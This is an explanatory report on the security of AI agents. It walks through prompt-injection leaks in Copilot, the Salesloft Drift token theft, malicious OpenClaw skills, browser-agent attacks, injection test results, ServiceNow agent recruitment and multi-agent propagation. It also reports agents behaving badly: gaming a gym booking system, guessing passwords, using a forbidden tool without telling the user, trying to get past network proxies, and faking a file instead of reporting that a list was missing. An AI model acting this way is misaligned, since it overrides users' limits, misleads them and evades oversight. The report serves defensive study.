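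Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells protection for AI systems, so its researchers have a commercial interest in that conclusion. The three successful attacks also don't show how many others Microsoft's defences stopped. Still, Microsoft's protections against prompt injection blocked none of the three, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix.

Another team attacked the same product in June 2026. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a flaw in the enterprise version of Copilot that let an attacker steal emails, meeting details and one-time login codes after a single click by the victim. Such a leak can be harmful even if the agent cannot change anything, because an attacker who obtains a valid code and already has the password may be able to enter another system and make changes there.

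| Case | How the attacker's text got in | How data could get out | When the vendor fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot flaw in *Trust No AI* | Phishing email | A link that the user clicked | July 2024 |
| EchoLeak | Email | An image, by way of a Teams service | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak | Public web form | Output to an untrusted address | By 8 September 2025 |
| ReLeak | Email | An image, by way of Bing; a link in a saved file; code in a sandbox | September to November 2026 |

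Vendors mostly responded by closing the output channel, which ordinary software can do reliably once the channel is known. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links at all. This stricter fix removes a whole class of leaks rather than one badly filtered case, but it makes the assistant less convenient. Neither approach keeps outsiders' text out of the prompt. As long as that text shares a prompt with private records, each new feature that can contact the outside world needs the same scrutiny.

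### Connectors and the Salesloft Drift theft

Embedded agents often use a connector to get data from another company's product. The customer approves the connection once, and the agent's vendor receives an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service use another without the customer's password. A vendor with many customers holds many of these tokens, so an attacker who breaks into the vendor can enter the customers' systems without attacking each one separately.

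This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. The attackers used stolen tokens for the theft. They did not use prompt injection or otherwise manipulate Drift's model.

The break-in had begun months earlier. Salesloft said in a statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, that the attackers had access to its account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. They then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections.

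According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report from Google's security researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce databases from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which suggests that they wanted the customer records mainly as a route to further systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

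Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google's investigators found that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connector to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token connected to the platform as potentially stolen.

Larsen and colleagues stress that the theft did not result from a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. The requests to the database came with valid credentials for an application that the customer had approved. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that the safety of customers' data depended on Salesloft's cloud security because Salesloft held the tokens, though most customers probably regarded Drift as one more approved application inside Salesforce.

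Giving each token access to fewer records and making it expire sooner would have reduced the damage, whereas a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Customers could also have kept less in those records. SpecterOps notes that many organisations had stored passwords and access keys in Salesforce, often attached to support cases or comments, so someone with a token for one database could get into several other systems.

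The Copilot leaks have no known victims, while this conventional theft may have affected hundreds of organisations. A company that tests only how an embedded agent responds to malicious text would miss this second kind of failure, which has done more documented harm.

### What a company gains and gives up

The advantages of embedding outweigh its drawbacks when an agent reads only text written by employees, such as internal policies, and has few outside connections. The advantages are weaker when the agent reads mail or support tickets, because embedding does little to separate outsiders' text from private records.

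The clearest benefit is that the agent uses the suite's existing permissions. The company doesn't have to design a new set, and employees cannot use the agent to open files they couldn't otherwise open in the suite. The agent also inherits every past mistake in those permissions. Suppose the personnel department once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole firm, in a folder that nobody visits. Without the agent, an employee would need to know where to look. An agent that searches everything its user can open may quote the spreadsheet in reply to an innocent question about pay.

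That disclosure can happen without an attacker. An attacker could also reach the spreadsheet by emailing any employee who uses the assistant. A company can reduce both risks by correcting its sharing settings before it turns the assistant on. This takes considerable work in a firm with years of accumulated files, which offsets part of the convenience of reusing permissions.

Wide sharing can also cause problems with an agent's output. *Integrated Agents*, guidance from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, suggests that an organisation may be justified in forbidding staff to send automatic reports to a group email address. The employee who sets up the report cannot know who will be in the group each time it goes out.

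Another advantage is that the vendor can patch the software centrally. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and ReLeak on its servers, it protected every customer at once, including those without a security team. If customers had run the software themselves, some would have installed the update late or never. But customers could not speed up the repair. Ravia's team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft and the researchers also kept the details private until the fix was ready, so customers had no specific warning that might have led them to switch Copilot off.

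Because the vendor controls updates, it can also change the agent's behaviour without the customer changing anything. The UK guidance warns that new back-end systems can alter how an agent interprets its instructions. An agent that sorted complaints correctly in January may sort them differently in June because the vendor has replaced the model. The guidance favours simple, predictable tasks because they are less vulnerable to such changes, and it calls for validation before an agent works on live data. The company needs to repeat that validation when the model changes, but it can do so only if the vendor announces the change or the company monitors results closely enough to notice it.

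An embedded agent can usually take fewer actions than one that can run any command on a laptop. This limited the damage EchoLeak could have done, since Copilot could expose records but the attacker had no way to alter them. However, the customer does not control whether the agent's abilities stay this limited. A company that approved an assistant for answering questions may later find that it also writes files and runs code. ReLeak shows that such additions can invalidate an earlier security assessment even if the company's own permissions have not changed.

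Vendors can also switch on a new agent feature for existing customers by default. The feature then starts with whatever access its users already have, before the customer has decided which records the agent should read or which outsiders can write to those records. An administrator who does not know about the feature cannot restrict it. The concern about default settings rests on reasoning about exposure, not on the leaks above or the Drift theft, which published accounts attribute to design flaws and stolen tokens respectively.

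The UK department recommends an inventory of the agents that staff build for themselves, with a detailed description of what each one does. The inventory can also cover features supplied by vendors. It would need to record whether each feature is on, which data stores the feature reads, whether outsiders can write to those stores, and which connectors hold tokens for the company's data. A company could then keep new features off until someone has recorded these details, if the vendor allows the features to be turned off.

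## Standalone agents on laptops, in browsers and on servers

A standalone agent has no host application to set its permissions, so it starts with whatever access its environment allows. On a laptop, it can usually open the user's files, run commands and read stored keys. In a browser, it can act on every website where the user is logged in. On a server, it works through a service account, often with nobody watching. Operators can narrow this access in all three settings. They have more freedom here than the customer of an office suite, but they have to do the work themselves.

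### What an agent on a laptop inherits

Operating systems mostly grant permissions to user accounts, not to individual programs. When a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal, the commands it runs can generally read and change anything the developer can. The agent needs some of that access to edit a project and run its tests. But the account may also hold keys to the company's cloud servers, browser sessions and private documents unrelated to the project.

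This access lets an agent do things its user never thought to forbid. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, why an unwanted scroll bar appeared in a web application. When he returned to his computer after stepping away, he saw the agent open a window in his regular Firefox browser and go to the faulty dialog. It then opened Safari and ran a short program that searched for its test page among the windows on his screen. He had not asked for browser automation and was fairly sure the agent couldn't control a browser window. The steps served the task and he reports no harm, but a user who relied on the agent's advertised features would have underestimated what it could do.

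### How outsiders reach a coding agent

Outsiders can influence a coding agent through a project's files, the packages it installs, its plug-ins and the descriptions of its tools. In an example from OpenAI's enterprise guide, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository whose files contain a planted instruction to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. OpenAI recommends repository rules that block both changes, and permissions that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it into the main code. The agent might still propose something harmful, but the change would not reach the finished product.

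The restriction on merging does less to protect the developer's laptop. A package contains other people's code, and some package managers run part of it during installation. A malicious package could therefore copy the developer's keys before anyone reviews the proposed fix. Once the agent has installed the package, the attack doesn't require manipulating the model. A rule about packages has to take effect before installation, for example by limiting downloads to a list the company has checked.

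Plug-ins can carry both malicious instructions and malicious code. Many are skills, which are files of instructions for a particular job, often with code. The instructions enter the model's prompt and the code runs on the machine, so a scanner that examines only the code can miss an attack in the instructions. OpenAI advises companies to prefer skills they own and have reviewed over downloads from uncurated collections. It considers scanning helpful, but not a substitute for knowing where a skill came from or limiting what it can do.

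Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the harness puts these descriptions in the prompt so the model can choose among the tools. A malicious server can describe a tool as harmless when it changes records. It can also include text meant to affect how the agent uses the agent's other tools. Because that text is already in the prompt, it can work even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. The person who connected the server may have seen only its name and a short list of functions.

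An accurate description does not make a tool safe either. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an untrusted MCP server whose code steals the user's data. A server can also change after a company has approved it. A connector that only reads data today may be able to write data after an update, so OpenAI recommends blocking new functions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. If another company runs the server, a reviewer can check the published functions but not everything that happens to the data, so sending the server less data is more dependable than a review.

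Attackers used this kind of supply chain in early 2026 on ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills that extend the personal assistant OpenClaw. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) on OpenClaw reports that the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some were disguised as YouTube downloaders, cryptocurrency trackers or tools for Google Workspace. According to the security firm Trend Micro, these delivered a program that steals data from Apple computers.

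The increase may reflect more uploads, wider scanning or both, and the count does not measure how many people installed the skills. The marketplace's vetting was the boundary that failed, since users submit many of the skills and there may be no rigorous checks. IMDA recommends choosing skills with public source code, a known publisher or a verifiable record of how they were built, and avoiding any that request permissions beyond their stated purpose.

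### OpenClaw, a personal agent that anyone can install

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and spread quickly, partly because it needs little setup. Users message it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack, and it can read local files, remember earlier work and connect to other applications. It began as a hobby project and did not go through extensive security testing before release. An employee can install it on a work computer without the IT department knowing.

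By default, OpenClaw gets the permissions of the account that installs it. Unless the user turns on its sandbox, it can open any file the account can open, including the keys and login tokens that OpenClaw stores. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore gets access to the services connected to it. The agent may also send messages and files to an outside model provider without the user realising.

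OpenClaw has no built-in way to give different people different permissions, so once an employee connects it to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there. A colleague who cannot open the employee's files could ask the agent for them. This confused deputy attack requires no hidden text. The employee can limit who posts in the channel or require approval for certain actions, but has to set up either measure outside OpenClaw.

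OpenClaw's long-term memory lets an attacker spread an attack over time. IMDA describes stored notes that each look reasonable but together cause the agent to send data out of the company when it next prepares a financial report. Restarting the agent does not remove the notes.

OpenCVE, a service that tracks software vulnerabilities, listed more than 400 for OpenClaw by late April 2026. Over 100 were rated high and more than ten critical, the level at which a remote attacker without a login could take full control. The total is partly due to the many people who look for flaws in a popular open-source program. The project had also released more than 100 updates by then, but these do not protect users who are still running an early version.

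Governments responded differently to OpenClaw. Chinese authorities reportedly told government agencies and state-owned companies in March 2026 not to install it on office devices, according to People Matters. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued an advisory on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026). IMDA recommends keeping OpenClaw off critical systems and off main work or personal devices with sensitive data, and running it on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine instead.

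IMDA also prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one agent that can do everything. If the agents do not share logins or memory, an attacker who hijacks a calendar agent cannot use it to change code. But people want OpenClaw because it can work across their mail, files and calendar. IMDA acknowledges this trade-off and asks users to accept the risk deliberately instead of just keeping the default settings. The risk grows if the agent also exchanges messages with strangers' agents on public networks.

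### Browser agents and the separation between websites

Web browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. For example, a recipe page cannot read a visitor's bank balance in the next tab. A browser agent weakens this protection because it can read the bank's page and type what it finds into the recipe page. If a prompt injection in the recipe page causes the agent to do this, the policy does not block it, because the agent's actions look like the user's own.

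The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes tests of several such browsers in January and February 2026. The researchers used one website to steal data from another in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, while its agent mode was on. They found conditions that would allow the same theft in other products, including Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome, if a prompt injection succeeded. The separation between websites in these browsers therefore depends on the agent's ability to resist prompt injection.

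Staufer and colleagues consider browser agents riskier than chat agents because they can run in the background, start in response to events and make transactions directly. OpenAI acknowledges part of this risk in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes an agent that clicks and types in the user's own browser as a higher-value target for attackers.

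Fortune (2025) reported in October that Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials, and a Watch Mode meant to keep the user attentive on sensitive sites. A logged-out agent can compare hotel prices but cannot change an existing booking, so this mode removes much of the convenience along with the risk. Some attacks also remain possible. One user showed that, while Atlas was working on a web page, the page could replace the clipboard's contents with a malicious link, which would cause harm when the person later pasted it.

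### How developers test browser agents

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since August 2025. In its first test, 23.6% of attacks across 123 cases succeeded when the agent had no defences, Willison reported. That November, Anthropic tested an updated version against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The success rate was 1%, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

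Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in 2026, reports success rates far above 1% in a later test with harder attacks. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, the model Anthropic was using in November 2025, and 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards from that month, which were built before these attacks were collected. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and the grading between the tests, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole increase from 1%.

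Anthropic has since added two more safeguards, and calls the combination auto mode. Probes, detectors trained to recognise injections, scan each web page before the model acts on it and warn the model about suspicious content. A separate classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks actions that do not match, so an attack has to get past both checks.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a test of this combination in 129 environments that the models had not seen in training. The attacker had ten attempts in each, and a program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning turned on:

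| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Environments breached without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Opus 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 on many ordinary tasks, but without safeguards, the attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. A company that upgrades to a stronger model therefore cannot assume that its browser agent has become harder to hijack.

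Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in about 48 of 1,290 attempts overall (3.70%). All of these successes were in 11 environments, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker finds a situation that the model handles badly.

Because attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, the 129 environments say more about the zero result than the 1,290 attempts do. Suppose that attackers could breach a fraction $p$ of all similar environments. The chance of seeing no breach in 129 of them would be $(1-p)^{129}$. Setting this chance at 5% gives a conventional upper limit for $p$:

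$$(1-p)^{129} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 2.3\%$$

A result of zero is therefore compatible with attackers being able to breach up to about one environment in 43. This estimate assumes that the test environments represent the pages an agent will encounter, but an attacker can search for unusual ones. In a different test, for the general release of Claude in Chrome, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 with both safeguards on, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low severity.

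An agent's security can depend as much on the setting in which it works as on its model. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 across settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attacks succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was 57.1%.

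Most studies of attacks lack evidence on deployment settings. Anthropic's tests provide some, but its coding and computer-use tests use different scenarios, which may account for part of the gap in success rates. By July the gap had nearly closed. For Opus 5 without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use. All the computer-use successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, and probes did not eliminate them.

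Anthropic's browser test covers only its own models. A benchmark it developed with the testing firm Gray Swan, British and American government institutes and other AI companies also covers other developers' models, in coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of at least one success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, but other developers also helped build the benchmark.

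OpenAI tests Atlas with an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from its own successes and failures. ITPro reports that OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that still work. This can shorten the time a known weakness stays open. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Anthropic's later results are much better than the figures from that period, but they come from tests with known attacks and do not contradict OpenAI's assessment.

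### Unattended agents on servers

Companies use server agents for work that should continue without a person present, such as sorting support requests overnight. A new server is potentially the safest of the three settings because it holds no personal files or browser sessions, and the operator can grant the agent only the access it needs. However, one agent often serves many people, and its service credential may cover all of their records. A hijacked server agent may therefore expose a whole department's data, rather than only what one employee can reach from a laptop. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen key works, but they do not stop an agent from misusing a valid one.

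Errors can also repeat for hours before anyone notices. OpenAI's guide lists runaway execution, in which an agent repeats actions that disrupt services or run up costs, among the failures to test for. An agent caught in a faulty loop might issue the same refund hundreds of times. An hourly cap on refunds, enforced by the payment system, would stop it even if the agent's own checks had failed.

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, prepared an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before deploying the agent, the company scored each type of request by the harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it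 proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated work every two weeks.

Dayos sensibly sorts tasks before automating them, but its classification of password resets and access requests as fully reversible is questionable. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted to an impostor, but the next audit could be two weeks away, and the impostor will still know whatever they read before then. For these requests, the agent proposes a solution and the requester confirms it, which offers no protection if the requester is the attacker. Requests for access to sensitive systems would fit better in the group that needs an engineer's approval.

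### Harm without an attacker

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered bookings at an Australian gym. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) said that the assistant had made changes in the booking system, without its user's approval, to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ASD calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

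Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because nobody had planted an instruction. A sandbox on the user's computer would probably not have helped either, because the assistant needed to contact the gym's booking system. The user could have stopped the removal if an approval prompt had shown the effect on the other customer. The gym could have protected all its customers by enforcing its booking rules on its own server and checking who may edit a waiting list.

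ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review their actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. It advises online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly and at scale. The advice to services matters more to the customer who lost a place in the queue, because that customer had no control over the assistant.

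An agent can destroy a large amount of work with a single action. In a case Landymore described, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season. An operator can recover from such a deletion only with a copy stored elsewhere. If the agent can also write to the backup drive, the same mistake may destroy both copies, so the backup needs separate permissions.

Anthropic has found milder cases by monitoring its own use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of the model. After a service accidentally logged out one early version, the agent guessed common passwords and then got in by another route that someone had left open. A later version fetched a web page with a command-line program that its instructions prohibited, and did not tell the user. In these cases the agent was trying to complete the user's task.

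Attempts to get around safety checks or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. At that rate, one person would rarely see an attempt, but a company whose agents produced a million outputs a month could see up to 100. The open route allowed the early version to enter the service, and an enforced limit on the command-line program would have stopped the later version.

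### Sandboxes, network limits and approval prompts

Because a harness does not itself provide isolation, an operator has to add limits that the agent cannot change.

A sandbox gives the agent fewer permissions than its user has, and the operating system enforces the limits. The agent may be able to write to one project folder, read a few shared programs and see nothing else. Every command the agent starts has the same limits, so they still apply after a successful prompt injection. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but IMDA considers neither containers nor virtual machines sufficient without further safeguards, such as limits on network access.

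Even a perfect sandbox cannot prevent harm to what it lets the agent access. A coding agent with permission to edit a folder can delete everything in it. If the agent has a login for online storage and permission to contact the service, a sandbox on the laptop does not protect the files stored online.

Network limits specify where the agent may send data. The simplest version is a firewall with a list of approved addresses. IMDA prefers a proxy, a server that all the agent's outside traffic must pass through. A proxy can inspect and record each request and limit how often the agent makes requests. It can also hold the credentials and add them to approved requests, so that the agent never sees them. A hijacked agent then cannot steal the credentials, but it can still use them for any request the proxy allows.

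Data can also leave through an approved destination. The Copilot leaks passed through Microsoft's own services, and a code-sharing site that a developer needs may also host an attacker's account. Blocking all network access would prevent this, but the agent could no longer download packages or look up documentation.

Agents sometimes try to get around these limits. During evaluations, Anthropic saw Opus 5 attempt several times to get past a network proxy, for example through mirror copies of blocked websites. An earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox with a technique similar to one that had worked for another model in training, but it failed because this sandbox did not have the same weakness. IMDA recommends that operators attempt forbidden actions before deployment, because a system setting can leave a written rule unenforced.

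An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. Deployments range from requiring approval for every action to requiring it only for serious steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The pause is reliable only if software enforces it, since a model can stop following an instruction to ask first. IMDA suggests testing the pause by asking the agent to clean up a folder. The agent should show which files it plans to delete, wait for an answer and keep the files if the person refuses.

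A reviewer can judge an action only by what the approval prompt shows. A request to "update booking" might hide the removal of another customer, so OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. As with the agent that drafts replies to customers, approving one action does not protect data that can leave by another path.

Users may also approve requests by habit. IMDA warns that constant approvals can cause alert fatigue, where people stop paying attention to requests, and automation bias, where they trust the system too readily. It suggests monitoring how often people overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. The problem is plausible, but IMDA does not establish how common it is. A high approval rate would not show that users approve by habit, because an agent that makes sensible requests should also get many approvals. An organisation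 could learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless request that a careful reviewer should reject.

Anthropic has reduced its reliance on such prompts. Claude in Chrome originally needed the user's approval for every action, but its classifier can now approve actions automatically unless users switch this off. Automatic approval avoids user fatigue, and the browser tests suggest that the classifier stops many attacks that the model alone would miss. But the classifier is also a model and can misjudge an action, and OpenAI advises against relying on such checks alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically. If a browser agent had access to a bank account and both the user and the classifier approved the wrong transfer, the bank's payment limit would still apply.

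## Several agents working inside one organisation

An organisation can divide a job among several agents, each with its own instructions, tools and permissions. This can improve security, because the agent that reads strangers' messages does not need permission to make payments. But agents act on one another's output, so a mistake or a planted instruction can pass from an agent with few permissions to one with many. Because the organisation controls all of these agents, it can change any of them, which it could not do if some had other owners.

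### Orchestrators, specialists and topologies

Suppose a manager asks for a comparison of three suppliers. An orchestrator divides the request among other agents, often specialists with instructions and tools for one kind of work. One might search the web, another read old contracts, and a third write the comparison. All three may run on the same model, but they count as separate agents because each works from its own prompt, usually with different tools.

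The topology is the pattern of who communicates with whom. In a star, every message passes through the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output, with no central coordinator. In a mesh, any agent can hand work to any other. Some systems also add agents or change the connections during a task. The main types have different strengths and weaknesses, which Baek and colleagues describe:

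| Topology | Possible security benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Star | The orchestrator is one place to enforce rules and separate permissions | An attacker who controls the orchestrator can misdirect every specialist |
| Chain | The organisation can check the work between stages | Later agents inherit an early error or planted instruction |
| Mesh | Agents can check one another's work | Safety depends on which peers an agent trusts, and a few malicious agents can sway the group |

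Shared memory can let agents influence each other even when the topology doesn't connect them directly. In a star, for example, one specialist can influence another by editing a file they both use. Sharing memory saves agents from repeating work, but it also mixes information that belongs to different people. Reid and colleagues cite research by Mireshghallah and others in which agents summarising meetings with several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions.

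### How common these systems are

In mid-2026, organisations often had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute found this after consulting online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups that supply agents. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents from different business functions through explicit protocols.

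Coding was the main exception, since commercial coding agents start other agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Some customer service systems also have a router that passes each query to a specialist agent. The router usually hands over the whole query in a single step, and often only one agent is active at a time, so there is little opportunity for misunderstanding.

The consultations covered a selection of companies in a fast-moving market and do not provide a percentage. They also provide more information about deliberate connections than accidental ones. Agents that work for different employees can affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code. A vendor can also connect a customer's agents by default, as ServiceNow did.

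### How a false statement becomes an accepted fact

When one agent hands work to another, its message often enters the second agent's prompt where a user's request would normally go. Developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority, so the second agent tends to treat the message as legitimate. The handoff can also hide where information came from, for example when the first agent summarises an email without mentioning that a stranger sent it.

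A false statement can spread this way without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, running OpenAI's o3 model, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look it up. Instead of reporting that the list was missing, the Claude agent created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list.

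The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the contacts for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person stopped it. The experiment used 2025 models, and the false belief wasted only time. In a company, the same process could lead a payment agent to rely on a record that another agent had made up.

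Labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it was based on would have made the empty file easier to recognise. The group already included models from different companies, but this did not prevent the error.

### ServiceNow and the recruitment of a more privileged agent

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can recruit one another when one cannot finish a task alone. In 2025 the security firm AppOmni showed that someone with very limited access could use this feature to reach confidential records. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) reported the finding that November.

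Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, tested two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. He set up an ordinary account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He used this account to submit a ticket with a hidden instruction.

When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agent followed the instruction. It lacked the tools for the task, so the platform found the second agent and passed the work to it. The second agent used the administrator's permissions to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello had created from the ordinary account, where he could read them. In other tests, agents gave an attacker's account administrator rights or emailed data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

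This was a confused deputy attack in which one agent recruited another. By default, Now Assist agents use the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, regardless of who wrote the text they read. Restricting the first agent to categorising tickets gave little protection because it could recruit an agent with more powerful tools. To assess how much damage such an agent could do, a company has to include the tools of every agent that agent can recruit.

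This was possible because, by default, the available models supported recruitment, and the platform put agents published to the same channel on one team and marked them as discoverable by each other. AppOmni found that users often did not realise their agents were on a team. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello also described it as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug.

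Customers therefore had to change their settings to protect themselves. AppOmni recommends requiring approval before an agent changes records or sends email, and dividing agents into teams that can each do only one task. Separate teams are more dependable because they remove the route to the privileged agent, whereas approval depends on the administrator noticing that a proposed change has nothing to do with categorising the ticket. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, but neither measure requires it. The firm demonstrated the weakness in its own tests and did not report any victims.

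*Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers exploited a weakness in Google's AI platform to create a malicious agent with a single edit permission. One compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. A company that treats such a permission as access to one agent would considerably underestimate its reach.

### Instructions that spread between agents

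In the ServiceNow case, the harmful instruction had to reach only one other agent. Two earlier papers, both from 2024, introduced the idea of instructions that keep spreading. *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, describes prompt injections that pass from one language model to another, and *Agent Smith*, by Gu and colleagues, describes a malicious image that spreads through a population of agents.

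Such an instruction spreads if an agent both follows it and repeats it in something that other agents read. Suppose each affected agent's output reaches $k$ new agents, and each of these follows and repeats the instruction with probability $q$. The average number of new agents affected by each one is

$$R = kq$$

and the expected number affected in round $n$ is $R^n$. If an output reaches four agents and half of them repeat the instruction, $R$ is 2 and the tenth round affects about 1,000 agents. If only a fifth repeat it, $R$ is 0.8 and the spread dies out. An organisation can therefore stop the spread by making agents more resistant or by reducing the number of agents that read each output.

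This simple model fits a large population better than a company with six agents, where there would soon be no new agents for the instruction to reach. In a small group, the main danger is that the instruction reaches an agent with the authority to pay, delete or publish.

Later experiments suggest that the safest topology depends on the attack. Baek and colleagues compare two of these experiments. In AiTM, an attacker manipulated messages between agents, and chains were particularly vulnerable. MAMA measured how much private information an attacker could recover, and chains and trees generally leaked less than other arrangements. These results are compatible because everything downstream in a chain depends on each message, but each agent has few others to which it can leak information.

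Evidence on multi-agent attacks is still thin, since only six of the 22 studies that Baek and colleagues examined tested multi-agent systems.

### The "Architecture Matters" experiments

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested how the arrangement of agents affects their response to a malicious user. The user could only type requests and had no access to the software or the model's internals. The researchers used three environments:

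- In a browser, they tested 100 harmful tasks such as phishing and fraud.
- On a desktop computer, they tested 44 tasks such as harassment and forging identity documents.
- In a coding environment, they tested 160 requests to write malicious software.

The study compared 13 configurations. One was a single agent with all the tools. In three, an orchestrator gave a general goal, a detailed plan or one action at a time to a single executor, the agent that carried it out. Three were stars, in which an orchestrator directed two, three or four specialists. Two arranged four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four used the four-specialist star or mesh and gave the agents access to either their own earlier reasoning or a full shared memory.

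Each attempt had one of four outcomes: the system refused during planning, an agent refused after receiving part of the work, the agents took some harmful actions without finishing, or they completed the harmful task. These are the completion rates for GPT-4o, the main model in the study, leaving out the two configurations in which agents saw only their own reasoning:

| Configuration | Browser | Code | Desktop |
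|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| One executor, general goal | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| One executor, one action at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star, two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star, three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star, four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain, four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
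| Mesh, four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
| Star, four specialists, shared memory | 33% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Mesh, four specialists, shared memory | 8% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

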